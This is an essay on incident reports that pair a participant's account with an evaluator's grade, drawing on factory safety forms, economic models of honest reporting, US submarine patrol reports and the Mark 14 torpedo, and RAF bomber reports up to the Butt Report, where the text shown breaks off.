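# Incident reports that pair a participant's account with an evaluator's grade: designs from war, industry and medicine, and their use for AI failures

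## What a paired report is and what its designer must decide

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, during dangerous work. Armed forces, airlines, nuclear plants, factories and hospitals all collect them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine such industries, including nuclear power and rail, for lessons on how to collect reports about artificial intelligence.

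The people who took part in an event usually know most about it, and they may also have the most to lose from an honest description. Some organisations deal with this by splitting the report in two. A paired report consists of an account by someone who took part in the event, and an evaluator's assessment that ends in a grade. The author is the person, team, company or AI system that took part and writes the account. The grader is the person or body that assesses the account and assigns the grade. ("Paired report" is a label of convenience, not a term of the trade.)

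In an invented case from the night shift in a soap factory, an operator writes that a carton jammed in the packing line at about ten past two. She stopped the line, opened the guard and pulled the carton out. While her arm was inside, the steel pusher that feeds the cartons came forward once and missed her. She shut the guard and restarted the line.

The next morning her supervisor compares this with the machine's log, which shows a pause command at 02:26 and no stop command. Pausing the line leaves the pusher under air pressure, while stopping it lets the air out. The two buttons sit side by side and look the same. He comments that the operator pressed the wrong button, had good reason to think the machine was dead, and came within a few centimetres of a crushed forearm. He then grades the account as mostly accurate, the incident as one that hurt nobody but could have caused serious injury,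 and the operator's actions as acceptable.

Real forms come close to this. The Health and Safety Executive's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook for British employers, includes a form on which the supervisor of the work briefly describes what happened in Part 1. The person responsible for health and safety then completes Part 2, which has boxes for the type of event and its actual or potential harm. The match is not exact, because in the workbook's filled-in example the machinist who cut his hand did not write Part 1 himself, and Part 2 has no box for whether Part 1 was right.

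An investigation differs from a paired report because its author took no part in the event. Investigators interview the participants, gather other evidence and write their own narrative, using only as much of the operator's words as they choose. A paired report keeps her whole account, including its mistakes, so a reader can compare it with the supervisor's comments and decide that the supervisor was wrong. The supervisor may do some investigating too, as he did when he opened the log, but he doesn't rewrite her account. An organisation can also use both, and use the grade on the paired report to decide which events deserve a full investigation.

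### What the grade measures

The supervisor gave three separate grades. An accuracy grade is a judgement of how closely the account matches other evidence, a severity grade of how bad the event was or could have been, and a conduct grade of how well the participants acted, given what they knew then. A small change to the story can change one grade without changing the others.

| Version of the event | Accuracy | Severity | Conduct |
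|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, no contact | Mostly good | No injury, potentially major | Acceptable |
| Wrong button, pusher breaks her wrist | Mostly good | Major injury | Acceptable |
| She had taped down the guard switch, and writes that she did | Good | No injury, potentially major | Poor |
| She had taped down the guard switch, and leaves it out | Poor | No injury, potentially major | Poor |

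An accuracy grade does not measure the participant's honesty. The operator believed she had stopped the line when she wrote that she had, but her statement does not match the log.

Severity is hard to grade when the harm that happened differs greatly from the harm that might have happened. A scale of actual harm alone would count only the one carton the soap factory lost. The Health and Safety Executive tells employers to set the level of investigation by combining the worst potential consequence with the likelihood of a repeat, rated on a five-step scale from "rare" to "certain".

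The same workbook sorts conduct into three groups. Slips and lapses are familiar actions that go wrong. Mistakes happen when somebody applies the wrong rule or reasons badly in an unfamiliar situation, and violations when somebody breaks a rule on purpose. Pressing the wrong one of two identical buttons is a slip, and the remedy is a new button. Taping down a guard switch is a violation, which calls for training and closer supervision. The wrong-button press should earn the same conduct grade whether or not the person broke her wrist, but a grader who knows about the injury may well mark it lower, an error called outcome bias.

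If a form has room for only one overall mark, "poor" on the operator's report could refer to her writing, the danger or her behaviour. She will probably assume it means her behaviour.

### Five design choices

The designer of a paired report must decide who writes the account, who assigns the grade and on what scale, who can read the result, and what the grade is for.

The natural choice is to have whoever was closest to the event write the account straight away, while memory is fresh. But one person sees only part of an event. Wei and Heim point out that different parties often hold different information about the same incident, which is a reason to collect more than one account. When a whole crew or company signs a single account, the reader gets the version its members could agree on.

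The designer must weigh a grader's knowledge against their independence. The supervisor in the soap factory knows why the buttons matter, but he may also be the man who asked for faster restarts and so be grading his own decision. An outsider has no stake in that decision but may never have seen a packing line. Outsiders can also have stakes of their own. According to Wei and Heim, regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on themselves. They add that agencies with no power to punish may find it easier to win reporters' trust.

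The designer must decide which of the three things the scale measures, how many steps it has, and what separates one step from the next. Actual harm can be graded by fairly definite tests. The Health and Safety Executive classes an injury as serious if it keeps someone from normal work for more than three consecutive days, and a fracture as major unless it is of a finger or toe. Nobody can write a test like that for an injury that didn't happen. Conduct is no easier to define, so the designer has to ask how often separate graders would give the same case the same grade, corrected for chance (inter-rater agreement).

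Access covers who may read the account, the grade and the underlying evidence, which can be three different groups, and who may know the author's name. Wei and Heim distinguish open reports from confidential ones, where only certain people learn the name, and from anonymous ones, where nobody but the reporter knows it. Anonymity is a particular problem for a paired report because the grader can't ask the author questions. Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, raise the same problem and add that anonymous reports may be unreliable, though they think anonymity can be worth having in a new system until people trust it. A designer must also decide whether the author sees the grade and can answer it.

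Finally, the designer must decide what the grade is for. A factory can use it to choose which machine to repair first, or put it in the operator's personnel file. Wei and Heim call these goals learning and accountability, and note that few systems pursue both because the two tend to require opposite designs. Their framework has seven dimensions, which cover most of the decisions above, including who reports, who receives the report and what happens next, but it doesn't include a grading scale, which a paired report needs.

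### Why a grade can spoil the account

Participants have a reason to slant their accounts if the grades affect their careers, but an account that nobody grades may go unchecked and unused. Most of the difficulty in designing a paired report comes from this conflict, and economists have analyzed parts of it fairly precisely.

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model an employer and an employee who works on a project. The employer cannot see how hard the employee works. Partway through, the employee privately learns the project's chance of success and tells the employer something about it, true or false. Some invented figures show the mechanism. Suppose that careful work costs the employee £100 worth of effort and raises the average chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. The bonus for success that just makes the effort worthwhile is the cost of effort divided by the gain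 in probability:

£100 / (0.7 − 0.5) = £500

If the employer pays that bonus based only on the outcome and lets every project run, the employee loses nothing by admitting that the project looks doomed.

An honest warning stops being free once the employer acts on it. If she cancels projects with poor prospects, an employee who sees a 20 per cent chance of success can expect £100 from keeping quiet (0.2 × £500) and nothing from speaking up, so she has to pay him at least £100 for the warning. But employees who slacked have poor prospects more often, so they collect this payment more often, and the reward for effort shrinks. In the best contract that Levitt and Snyder find, an employee who warns of failure earns less than one who succeeds and more than one who fails without warning. The employer also does better if she can commit to continuing some projects that she expects to lose money, because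 cancelling fewer projects keeps pay tied to effort.

The employee in Levitt and Snyder's model makes a forecast, while the soap factory's operator looks back, so the model only partly applies. Its ranking still seems to hold: an author who reports trouble should end up better off than one who hides it and gets found out. The difficulty is detecting what was hidden, because the model assumes that the result of every completed project becomes known, whereas nobody would have had a reason to open the factory's log if the operator had written nothing.

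Experiments suggest that people do make this sort of calculation. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the other player to do, and those expectations were correct on average.

A grade can also push an account towards the grader's opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's view when the firm relies on the supervisor's subjective judgement of their work. The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, gives a simple example. A boss wants an estimate of some number. She has a rough one, and her employee can work to get a better one. If no better evidence will appear later, she can reward him only for being close to her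 estimate, so he has a reason to guess it and move his towards it. A supervisor who grades an account's accuracy with nothing to check it against is in the same position. If an operator knows that his supervisor thinks night-shift operators are careless, he has a reason to write an apology, because that is what will earn a good grade.

Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to get honest answers. The equivalent here would be to drop the grade, but that has drawbacks too. According to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter on the strengths and weaknesses of reporting systems, managers can be overwhelmed by reports of trivial mishaps, and a system can decay into a list of problems that everybody knows about and few have a reason to fix. A severity grade would distinguish the operator's report from the trivial ones. An accuracy grade would matter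 even more to the engineer who has to act on it, because with only her account he would look for a nonexistent fault in the stop circuit.

### Near misses, independent records and reporting protection

The operator's event was a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. Barach and Small define near misses as indistinguishable from harmful events in everything except the outcome, and cite estimates that they happen 3 to 300 times as often. People also find it easier to be frank about them. The Health and Safety Executive describes a hypothetical worker who lets boiling water out of the wrong valve. If nobody is hurt, he explains that all the valves look alike, but if a colleague is scalded, he says he has no idea how it happened. However, a near miss leaves no casualty and often no damage, so the organisation learns of it only if somebody decides to report it. How much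 near misses reveal about accidents also depends on whether the two have the same causes, and *Motivations for Incident Reporting* cites research on both sides of that question.

An independent record is evidence that the author of the account did not produce, such as photographs, radar tracks or computer logs. It gives the grader something other than his own opinion to check the account against, which avoids the yes-man problem. The log in the soap factory shows a pause command but not what the operator believed when she pressed the button, and a conduct grade depends on what she believed. Records can also be wrong. The operator wrote ten past two and the log has 02:26, so the supervisor should check the machine's clock before he marks her down. The record also has to stay out of her control, because it is no longer independent if she can edit it or choose which pages the supervisor gets.

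Reporting protection is a rule that limits how anyone can use a report to punish or sue its author. British aviation law has a detailed example in *Article 16 Protection of the information source*. Employers may not hold a report against the employee who made it, and nobody may use its contents against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates the industry, must keep names out of the national database and must not bring proceedings over unintended breaches of the law that it learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility. Somebody has to decide whether these exceptions apply, and to do so they must grade the author's conduct. Under a rule like this, the operator who pressed the wrong button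 could write freely, but the one who taped down the guard switch could not be sure she was protected. Without her account, the factory may never learn that its operators tape down guards.

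## United States submarine patrol reports, 1941 to 1945

During its war against Japan, the United States Navy produced something close to a paired report for every submarine patrol. The captain wrote an account when the patrol ended. Each of his superiors in turn read it and added a written comment, called an endorsement, that stayed with the report as it passed up the chain of command. The most senior submarine officer in the chain decided how much damage to credit to the boat and whether the patrol counted as successful.

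A submarine on patrol operated alone and rarely used its radio, so these officers usually had one account of what had happened and little to check it against.

### What the captain wrote

Captains wrote their reports under standard headings. Clear, a retired submariner who led the effort to put the reports online, lists 22 of them. The narrative and the attack data matter most, but others cover weather, radar, mechanical defects and crew health.

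The sixth patrol of USS Wahoo, in the Sea of Japan in August 1943, is a good example because an admired captain did badly. *U.S.S. WAHOO, Report of War Patrol number SIX* (Morton, 1943) describes nine attacks on six merchant ships over four days. Morton, the captain, fired ten torpedoes, of which nine missed and one hit its target but failed to explode.

Morton timed his entries to the minute and often gave his reasons. Early on 17 August he had a perfect position for a shot at 600 yards, but he waited for the range to increase because the only torpedo that had hit so far had run 1,150 yards. This shot missed. That night he tried a low-power shot, hoping the torpedo would hold its depth better, and missed again. On the next attack a second freighter passed close to the target just as he fired, and he wrote "still no hit!!!" He radioed a complaint about his torpedoes on 18 August, and the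 next day his superiors ordered him home.

A separate form for each attack records the position, the target's estimated size, course and speed, and the range. A table after the forms gives the depth setting and serial number of every torpedo. Each form also has a line for how the crew determined the damage. On the way home Wahoo sank three Japanese fishing boats with her guns, and for each one Morton wrote "Observation by ships company" on this line. His file has no equivalent of the photographs that the Royal Air Force used to check its bomber crews.

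He didn't leave out the undignified parts. One propeller shaft squealed, and sixteen men caught pubic lice, which the crew treated with diesel fuel.

### Three endorsements and a verdict

Morton signed the report on 29 August, the day he reached Pearl Harbor. By 8 September three officers had commented on it, and all praised his approaches but objected to his habit of firing one torpedo at a time. The usual alternative was a spread, in which the crew aimed several torpedoes at slightly different points so that one should hit even if the captain had misjudged the target's speed or course.

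| Date | Endorser | On the attacks | On the single torpedoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Division commander | Skilful approaches to excellent firing positions | A natural reluctance to waste torpedoes, but spreads are essential |
| 6 September | Squadron commander | As aggressive as ever, from ideal positions | Understandable but wrong; fire at least two, preferably three |
| 8 September | Force commander | Nine aggressive attacks | Undoubtedly contributed to the failure |

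The criticism grew harsher as the report moved up the chain of command. The squadron commander thought no one could determine accurately why the torpedoes had missed, but he suspected their shallow depth settings. Two days later the force commander, Charles Lockwood, was investigating the failure but had no doubt that firing single shots had contributed to it. He concluded, "This patrol is not considered successful for Combat Insignia award."

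The combat insignia is a badge for submariners who have completed a successful war patrol, with stars for further ones. The U.S. Navy's *Submarine Patrol Insignia Qualifications* (2024) still covers service back to December 1941. A patrol qualifies if the force commander decides that the boat sank or helped sink at least one enemy vessel, or carried out a combat mission of comparable importance. Read literally, this rule would have qualified Wahoo, which had sunk three vessels. Either the wartime rule was stricter or Lockwood didn't count fishing boats.

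The verdict was a grade of results, and it applied to the whole crew, including men who had no part in aiming a torpedo. The comments on Morton's skill and tactics amounted to a separate, fairly good grade for conduct. Nobody explicitly graded the accuracy of his report. The division commander did add some evidence about the dud, noting that both sound operators heard it strike and the officer at the periscope saw spray, but all three witnesses belonged to Morton's crew.

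The damage credited to Wahoo shows how much the graders relied on Morton's own estimates. Lockwood credited the submarine with three sampans totalling 96 tons, the sum of the figures on Morton's gun attack forms (36, 25 and 35). Morton's list of ships sighted put the second boat at 30 tons instead of 25, but none of the endorsers mentioned the difference.

The evaluators also made mistakes. The squadron commander wrote that all the track angles were close to 90 degrees, meaning the torpedoes approached the targets' sides nearly square on. Morton's table lists angles of 45, 60, 60, 150 and 176 degrees for five of the ten torpedoes. The division commander thought Morton had taken the 150-degree shot in the hope of a glancing blow, but Morton wrote that he wanted a longer run. Morton may have given him the other reason in conversation.

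Three months earlier the same captain, Morton, had returned from a much better patrol. The U.S. Navy's file on it, *U. S. S. WAHOO*, credits him with three ships sunk and two damaged. The squadron commander counted seven hits from 24 torpedoes and estimated that faulty torpedoes had cut the results by as much as half. Lockwood called the patrol an "outstanding example of how to conduct submarine warfare". At least two of its attacks used a single torpedo, and neither officer objected. That looks like outcome bias, but Morton returned with no torpedoes left, so he may have fired single shots because he was running out.

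Later official histories omit the criticism of Morton's tactics. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Wahoo (SS-238)* attributes the failure of the sixth patrol to poor torpedo performance.

### Who could read the reports

Morton addressed his report to the Commander in Chief of the United States Fleet, by way of his division, squadron and force commanders. The squadron commander sent a copy of his comments back to Wahoo, so Morton could read at least one grader's opinion of him and act on it quickly. According to the Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships' *History of USS Wahoo (SS-238)*, Morton asked to return to the Sea of Japan and sailed on 9 September, the day after Lockwood signed. Wahoo sank with all hands on that patrol.

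Lockwood addressed his letter on the fifth patrol to the whole Pacific submarine force, and enclosed both Morton's account and the squadron commander's comments. Other captains could therefore also learn how Morton attacked and what his superiors thought of it.

The letters were confidential, and the navy told the public almost nothing about its submarines. That policy helped to mislead the Japanese, who could not check their own claims against American announcements. At the end of the war they listed 468 American submarines as definitely sunk. The Naval History and Heritage Command puts the number lost in combat operations at 48.

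According to Clear, the declassified patrol reports sat almost unread on microfilm in a handful of museums until volunteers digitised more than 1,600 of them. They have been free to read online since 2009.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

For almost two years, captains reported that their torpedoes didn't work, and the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons department, blamed the captains. The bureau had developed the Mark 14, the navy's newest submarine torpedo, at Newport, Rhode Island. It designed the torpedo's trigger, the Mark 6 exploder, to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where an explosion does the most damage. The exploder could also fire on contact.

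Cox writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017) that nobody fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. In exercises, a camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and a torpedo passed if it ran under the target.

The torpedo had three main faults. It ran about ten feet deeper than set, its magnetic exploder often went off too early, and its contact trigger often failed when it struck a ship. Each fault hid the next, because a torpedo that passed under a ship could not reveal a faulty contact trigger.

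Complaints began almost at once. On 24 December 1941 the captain of USS Sargo fired twelve torpedoes at four targets, the last four from a textbook position, and hit nothing. The bureau responded to such reports by saying that the crews were making mistakes. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, describes an inspection at Pearl Harbor in late January 1942 in which the inspector secretly turned a gyroscope backwards to see whether a submarine officer would notice. The officer noticed, and the inspector pointed out no faults in the maintenance, but he still blamed the crews in his report. The story comes from an officer on the submarine command's staff, by way of Clay Blair's 1975 history *Silent Victory*, so it is one side's version.

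The patrol reports could not show whether the captain or the torpedo was at fault for a miss. From the periscope, a captain saw the ship sail on unharmed whether he had misjudged its speed or the torpedo had run under its keel. Someone else had to decide the cause. The Bureau of Ordnance did so, although it was responsible for the torpedoes and had a strong interest in the answer.

Months of patrol reports had not settled whether the torpedoes ran too deep. Lockwood, who then commanded submarines in Western Australia, settled the question in a few weeks by testing them. According to an account published by the Naval Submarine League, an association of submarine supporters, his men hung a fishing net in the water near Albany on 20 June 1942 and fired torpedoes through it from 850 yards. The holes were 11 to 15 feet below the depth they had set. The bureau disputed the method. Lockwood repeated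 the test, found that the torpedoes ran 11 feet too deep, and asked the bureau to run its own. On 1 August its engineers confirmed an error of ten feet. By the time of the net tests, according to Cox, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat.

Lockwood graded the reports and also looked for an independent record. The bureau had not approved his tests, and the League describes them as a risk to his career. The reports still helped him decide what to test.

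With the depth corrected, more torpedoes exploded early. In April 1943 the captain of USS Tunney fired ten at three aircraft carriers from close range. Cox writes that seven would have hit, but they exploded too soon and only slightly damaged one ship. Lockwood, now in charge of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, combined his captains' reports with decoded Japanese radio messages that described premature explosions. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic exploder. The next day the bureau asked him why.

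Submarines in the south-west Pacific kept their magnetic exploders until March 1944. Their commander, Ralph Christie, had led the exploder's development as a young officer, according to Matthews, so captains had to send complaints about it to one of its designers. In September 1943 the captain of USS Grouper called it "a really useless mechanism" in his patrol report to Christie.

The last fault became apparent in July 1943, when Dan Daspit, captain of USS Tinosa, fired repeatedly from good positions at a large tanker that had stopped. The torpedoes struck its side without exploding. The League counts eight shots, while Matthews, relying on a television documentary, counts twelve after the one that stopped the ship. According to Matthews, Daspit kept his last torpedo to take home as evidence. The failures were also convincing evidence because the tanker was stationary, so Daspit could not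 have misjudged its speed.

Lockwood's men then fired torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii and recovered one that had failed. Its firing pin had moved, but not far or hard enough to set off the charge. When they dropped ten dummy warheads fitted with exploders from 90 feet onto a steel plate, seven failed in the same way. A square hit slowed the torpedo so violently that the pin jammed on its guide rails, whereas a glancing hit often left it free to work. By mid-October 1943, every submarine leaving Pearl Harbor carried torpedoes with a modified pin.

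So the captains who lined up the best shots were the most likely to fire duds. On 6 September 1943, the squadron commander praised Wahoo's track angles for being close to 90 degrees, the angle at which the contact trigger failed most often. But the bad pin explains only one of Morton's ten failures, because the other nine torpedoes missed. Two of those nine broke the surface and exploded, and nobody established what went wrong with the other seven.

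### Captains who inflated their targets

The dispute over the torpedo also affected what some captains wrote. Torpedoes were scarce at the start of the war, and Matthews writes that the navy told captains to rely on the magnetic exploder so that they could use one torpedo per ship. Captains who no longer trusted the exploder wanted to fire several. Cox found that some of them disconnected it without permission and inflated the estimated tonnage of their targets in their patrol reports to justify the extra torpedoes.

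Cox names no captains and gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how common this was. The motive is easy to believe, because a captain could expect criticism from graders who had not seen the ship if he fired four torpedoes at a small freighter, but probably not if he fired them at a large one.

The same estimates helped determine the damage credited to the boat. On his attack forms for Wahoo's fifth patrol, Morton named two of the ships he sank and listed them at 9,527 and 9,467 tons. Lockwood credited him with those exact figures in his letter. Nothing suggests that Morton exaggerated them, but a captain who added a few thousand tons to excuse his torpedo use would also have improved his record.

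An honest warning has to be rewarded more than silence, as in Levitt and Snyder's model. The submarine captains had been giving honest warnings since December 1941, and the bureau had responded by blaming their poor shooting.

### Did the navy relieve a third of its captains?

Submariners often repeat the claim that the navy removed a third of its submarine captains from command in the first year of the war because they were too timid. If that is true, a captain who wrote a disappointing patrol report was at serious risk of losing his command.

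Blair estimated that about 40 of 135 submarine captains, almost 30 per cent, were relieved of command in 1942. He gave poor health, battle fatigue and lack of results as the reasons, "mostly the last". In *The First Skipper Problem*, Junge checked this against patrol records and later assignments and found that 29 of 131 captains, or 22 per cent, were relieved for cause. Only 14 of them, about 11 per cent of all captains, lost their commands over poor patrols. Ten had physical or mental health problems, three had planned badly or had bad luck, and no reason survives for the other two.

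Junge's count is better documented, but it may be too low. Blair interviewed many veterans, and a superior who wanted to spare a man embarrassment could have recorded his removal as a routine transfer. Even Blair's figure is less than a third, though, and 11 per cent is far below what the story of a mass purge of timid captains implies.

Most captains who returned without results kept their commands. Junge counts almost 200 patrols in the first year, of which 76 included no attack. He also puts the chance of firing a torpedo on a patrol at one in three, but by his own count more than 60 per cent of patrols must have included an attack. In the Atlantic, only 5 of 114 patrols sank a ship, and he found no captain there whom the navy relieved for lack of results.

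Relief usually did not end an officer's career either. Junge finds that about 60 of more than 700 officers were relieved during the war, and 25 of those relieved commanded a submarine or ship again. Five of the 14 removed over poor patrols later commanded another submarine, and four received the Navy Cross, the second-highest award for valour, for those same patrols. Marvin Kennedy, Morton's predecessor in Wahoo, received a Silver Star for his last patrol in the submarine, even though his superiors removed him after it for not being aggressive enough.

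In 1942 the commander of Submarine Division 42 relieved Morton of command of USS Dolphin, calling the boat filthy and Morton incompetent to fix it. Morton considered the Dolphin a death trap. Another senior officer, who knew him from football at the Naval Academy, helped him get a second chance, and in Wahoo he compiled one of the best records of the war. The first endorsement on his sixth patrol also came from Submarine Division 42, though the division may have had a different commander by then.

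Joseph Callaghan's case bears more directly on whether captains could be frank without risking their commands. His submarine, USS Porpoise, was in pieces in the Philippines when the war began, and he got her to sea within about two weeks. On the patrol that followed, he attacked two ships and hit neither. In his report he blamed exhaustion for one badly executed shot and wrote that he would not have fired it had he been in "full possession of his mental faculties". The navy relieved him as soon as the patrol ended. This was probably the right decision, since Callaghan later told Blair that he had lacked the stamina for the job. He went on to command other ships, but a tired captain who heard that he had been relieved would still have had a reason to leave exhaustion out of his own report.

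Accounts from other officers also mattered. Donald McGregor lost command of USS Gar after two patrols without an attack, and his superiors gave him a new submarine, USS Seahorse. After one patrol, his executive officer, the second in command, complained that McGregor was failing in his duty. The force commander removed McGregor and gave the executive officer command. A second account from the same boat can reveal what the captain leaves out, though in this case the officer who gave it stood to replace the captain.

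The official doctrine encouraged graders to look for faults in the captain. The Pacific Fleet Submarine Force's *Current Doctrine Submarines* (1944), which Lockwood signed, makes maximum damage to enemy shipping the primary task and says that no form of warfare fails more easily through the individual commander's mistakes or hesitation. That may well be true, but the assumption is unhelpful when the torpedoes are faulty. Cox notes that several captains had already lost their commands by the time the depth fault was proved, though he thinks some of them deserved to.

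Junge doubts that removing captains made much difference. He compares the patrols with ten or more attacks, whose captains were clearly not timid. In 1942, three such patrols made 35 attacks and sank 13 ships, or about 0.37 ships per attack. In 1944, eleven made 120 attacks and sank 65 ships, or about 0.54 per attack. Working torpedoes probably explain part of the increase, although radar, experience and the supply of targets had also changed.

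### Counting the sinkings after the war

After the war, investigators could compare the credits with Japanese losses, and the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee drew up the standard list. On Eternal Patrol's *Pampanito sinkings*, a page on a website about lost submariners, compares the two counts for one boat, USS Pampanito. The Submarine Operations Research Group, the navy's wartime analysts, credited her with 13 ships and 51,100 tons. The committee credited her with 5 ships and 27,332 tons.

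Pampanito's case alone cannot show how inaccurate the whole fleet's credits were, but it was not the only one. Kennedy claimed a freighter and a submarine on Wahoo's second patrol, and the Naval History and Heritage Command notes that post-war checks confirmed neither. Captains could make such mistakes honestly because many attacks took place at night, and a submarine usually had to dive and get away before anyone could watch the target sink. Airmen made similar mistakes in better light. Cox writes that at the Battle of the Coral Sea they mistook many near misses by bombs for torpedo hits.

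The committee's list is also incomplete, because it left out merchant ships under 500 tons and usually small warships converted from merchant ships. Lockwood credited Wahoo with 96 tons of sampans in September 1943, which the 500-ton rule would exclude. Alden and McDonald's later research credits Pampanito with 6 ships and 27,713 tons, 381 tons more than the committee did. The difference could be a single vessel too small for the committee to count.

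A size limit is reasonable for measuring how much shipping Japan lost, but less fair for judging a captain who spent his patrol hunting small craft. The list also omits ships that were damaged but survived, even those that needed months of repairs, although wartime endorsements credited damage separately. The committee counted ships "known or believed" to have been lost, which left room for error where Japanese records were missing or unclear. Its totals are probably closer to the truth than the wartime credits, but they are still a second grade on a different scale.

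The new totals came too late to help anyone during the war. By then the navy had awarded badges and medals and given or taken away commands, and some of the authors, including Morton, were dead.

### The USS Connecticut investigation

The navy still uses endorsements, but after a serious accident someone other than the captain may write the report. On 2 October 2021 the submarine USS Connecticut struck an uncharted underwater mountain in the South China Sea. The navy appointed a rear admiral to investigate. He wrote the account and concluded that the crew could have prevented the grounding. Senior commanders then added endorsements, much as Morton's superiors had. In November the commander of the Seventh Fleet removed the captain, his executive officer and the boat's senior enlisted sailor. The navy published a redacted version of the investigation in May 2022.

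An investigator isn't defending his own command, as Morton was, but the endorsers then comment on his account instead of the captain's.

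## Bomber crews' reports and the Butt Report of 1941

American submarine captains sometimes claimed ships that had not sunk, and nobody could correct the count until after the war. British bomber crews made a similar mistake over Germany, but a civil servant discovered it in 1941 using several hundred photographs.

From the spring of 1940 Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that attacked Germany, flew mostly at night, because German fighters shot down too many of its aircraft by day. When a crew landed, an intelligence officer asked them where they had been and what they had hit. Staff officers combined the answers into a summary of the raid, which counted the aircraft that had attacked the target and described the damage. This was a loose kind of paired report, in which the crew gave the account and the intelligence officer and the staff above him graded it, mainly by deciding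 whether to believe that the aircraft had attacked its target.

The summaries were detailed. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, reproduces one for 7 October 1940, when 42 aircraft set out for Berlin. According to the staff, 33 of them completed the attack, their bombs fell around individual power stations and railway yards, and fires were visible from 100 miles away.

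### What the crew and the officer could see

A night bomber's navigator worked mainly by dead reckoning, calculating the aircraft's position from its speed, heading, time in flight and an estimate of the wind. If the wind estimate was wrong by 20 miles an hour, after two hours the aircraft would be 40 miles from its calculated position. The crew could correct the error only by recognising something on the ground in the dark.

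Finding the target itself was no easier. The flares crews dropped often failed, and searchlights dazzled the men. Anti-aircraft fire kept the bombers high, and the Germans lit dummy fires to draw their bombs. D. A. C. Dewdney, an oil expert who advised the command, toured its squadrons in early 1941 and concluded that the man aiming the bombs usually could not see the target. He could see flashes and fires but could tell little from them about what was burning.

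The intelligence officer had not even seen the flashes. He could notice when a crew contradicted itself, but if all its members sincerely believed they had bombed Essen, he could not discover that they had bombed somewhere else. Dewdney thought a good deal depended on the quality of these officers. He had also tried to get more information from the interviews. In September 1940 the command circulated his questions for crews who had attacked oil plants. The questions asked how the buildings ran and whether any chimneys the crews had hit stood near the distillation columns or the power houses. Less than a year earlier, Air Vice-Marshal Coningham, who commanded the Whitley bombers, had reported that crews could not make out separate buildings from above three or four thousand feet.

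By December 1940 Coningham had collected examples of navigation errors as large as a hundred miles. Some pilots had flown above solid cloud, trusted the forecast wind, and assumed that the first gap was over their target. Crews who got lost on the way home were "nearly always" convinced that they had found the target on the way out.

### How the graders came to share the error

On the night of 7 November 1940, crews in three types of bomber attacked the Krupp arms factory at Essen. Their descriptions differed so much that they could have been of different cities.

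| Aircraft | Time of attack | What the crews reported |
|---|---|---|
| Wellingtons | 8.10 to 10.26 p.m. | Huge fires, a building at white heat, explosions for 45 minutes |
| Hampdens | 9.26 p.m. to 12.35 a.m. | Bomb bursts; one crew saw a large blaze |
| Blenheims | 11.15 to about 11.45 p.m. | Four flashes and some fires |

Bomber Command's headquarters found this odd, since the Wellingtons and Hampdens had overlapped by an hour, and asked the groups that ran the squadrons to explain. Each group stood by its own crews. The senior staff officer of the Wellington group decided that cloud had kept the Hampdens from reaching Essen. He wrote that his own pilots were "very open in their reports" and did not hesitate to admit missing a target. The only photograph anyone mentioned came from a Wellington and showed some woods, and the Wellington group judged it "not operationally important".

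He may well have been right that his pilots were honest, but honest pilots could still be wrong about where they had been. A grader who has only the author's testimony can check whether the author is sincere and consistent. If an honest author is mistaken, a conscientious grader will probably approve the mistake, and the next reader will take the grade as confirmation from a second person.

Dewdney's estimates of the damage to German oil plants show how a calculation can hide its dependence on crews' reports. He started with the weight of bombs aimed at each plant, then assumed that they landed 300 yards from the aiming point on average and that each 500-pound bomb destroyed everything within 25 yards. In September 1940 he told the head of Bomber Command that the results so far were "satisfactory". The few reconnaissance photographs showed disappointingly little damage, but he trusted his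 arithmetic over them because photographs of bombed sites in Britain had also shown less damage than people on the ground had found. But his arithmetic assumed that the crews had found the plants, so it was not a second source of evidence.

Reports from inside Germany seemed to confirm the crews' claims. One from October 1940 cited an estimate by "well informed industrialists" that bombing had affected about a quarter of the country's productive capacity. Air Vice-Marshal Harris, who then commanded the Hampdens, was so pleased with such reports that he complained about the lack of newspaper coverage.

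On Christmas Eve 1940 a Spitfire took clear daylight photographs of two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen. According to the crews, 196 aircraft had attacked these plants with 260 tons of bombs, but the photographs showed no major damage and few craters nearby. Dewdney soon told his commander that the average error must have exceeded 300 yards on at least some flights. The Air Staff, which directed the air force's strategy, still hoped for accurate bombing on clear moonlit nights, and in April 1941 its planners began assuming an average error of 600 yards.

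### Butt's comparison

Aiming errors mattered little if the aircraft were over the wrong town. Lord Cherwell, who ran a small statistical office for Prime Minister Winston Churchill, doubted the crews' navigation and arranged for someone outside the air force to examine it. D. M. Butt of the War Cabinet secretariat did the work in the first half of August 1941.

Some bombers carried a camera that photographed the ground by the light of a flare. An analyst who could match the picture to a map could tell where the aircraft had been. Butt examined 633 such photographs, all supposedly of the target area, from more than 500 flights in June and July 1941. The flights were part of over a hundred separate raids, according to War History Online, a popular history site. Butt compared the photographs with the raid summaries and other records, and accepted a crew's claim if the aircraft had come within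 five miles of its target.

This was a generous test. A circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles, so a crew could pass and still have bombed open fields.

| Aircraft recorded as having attacked | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

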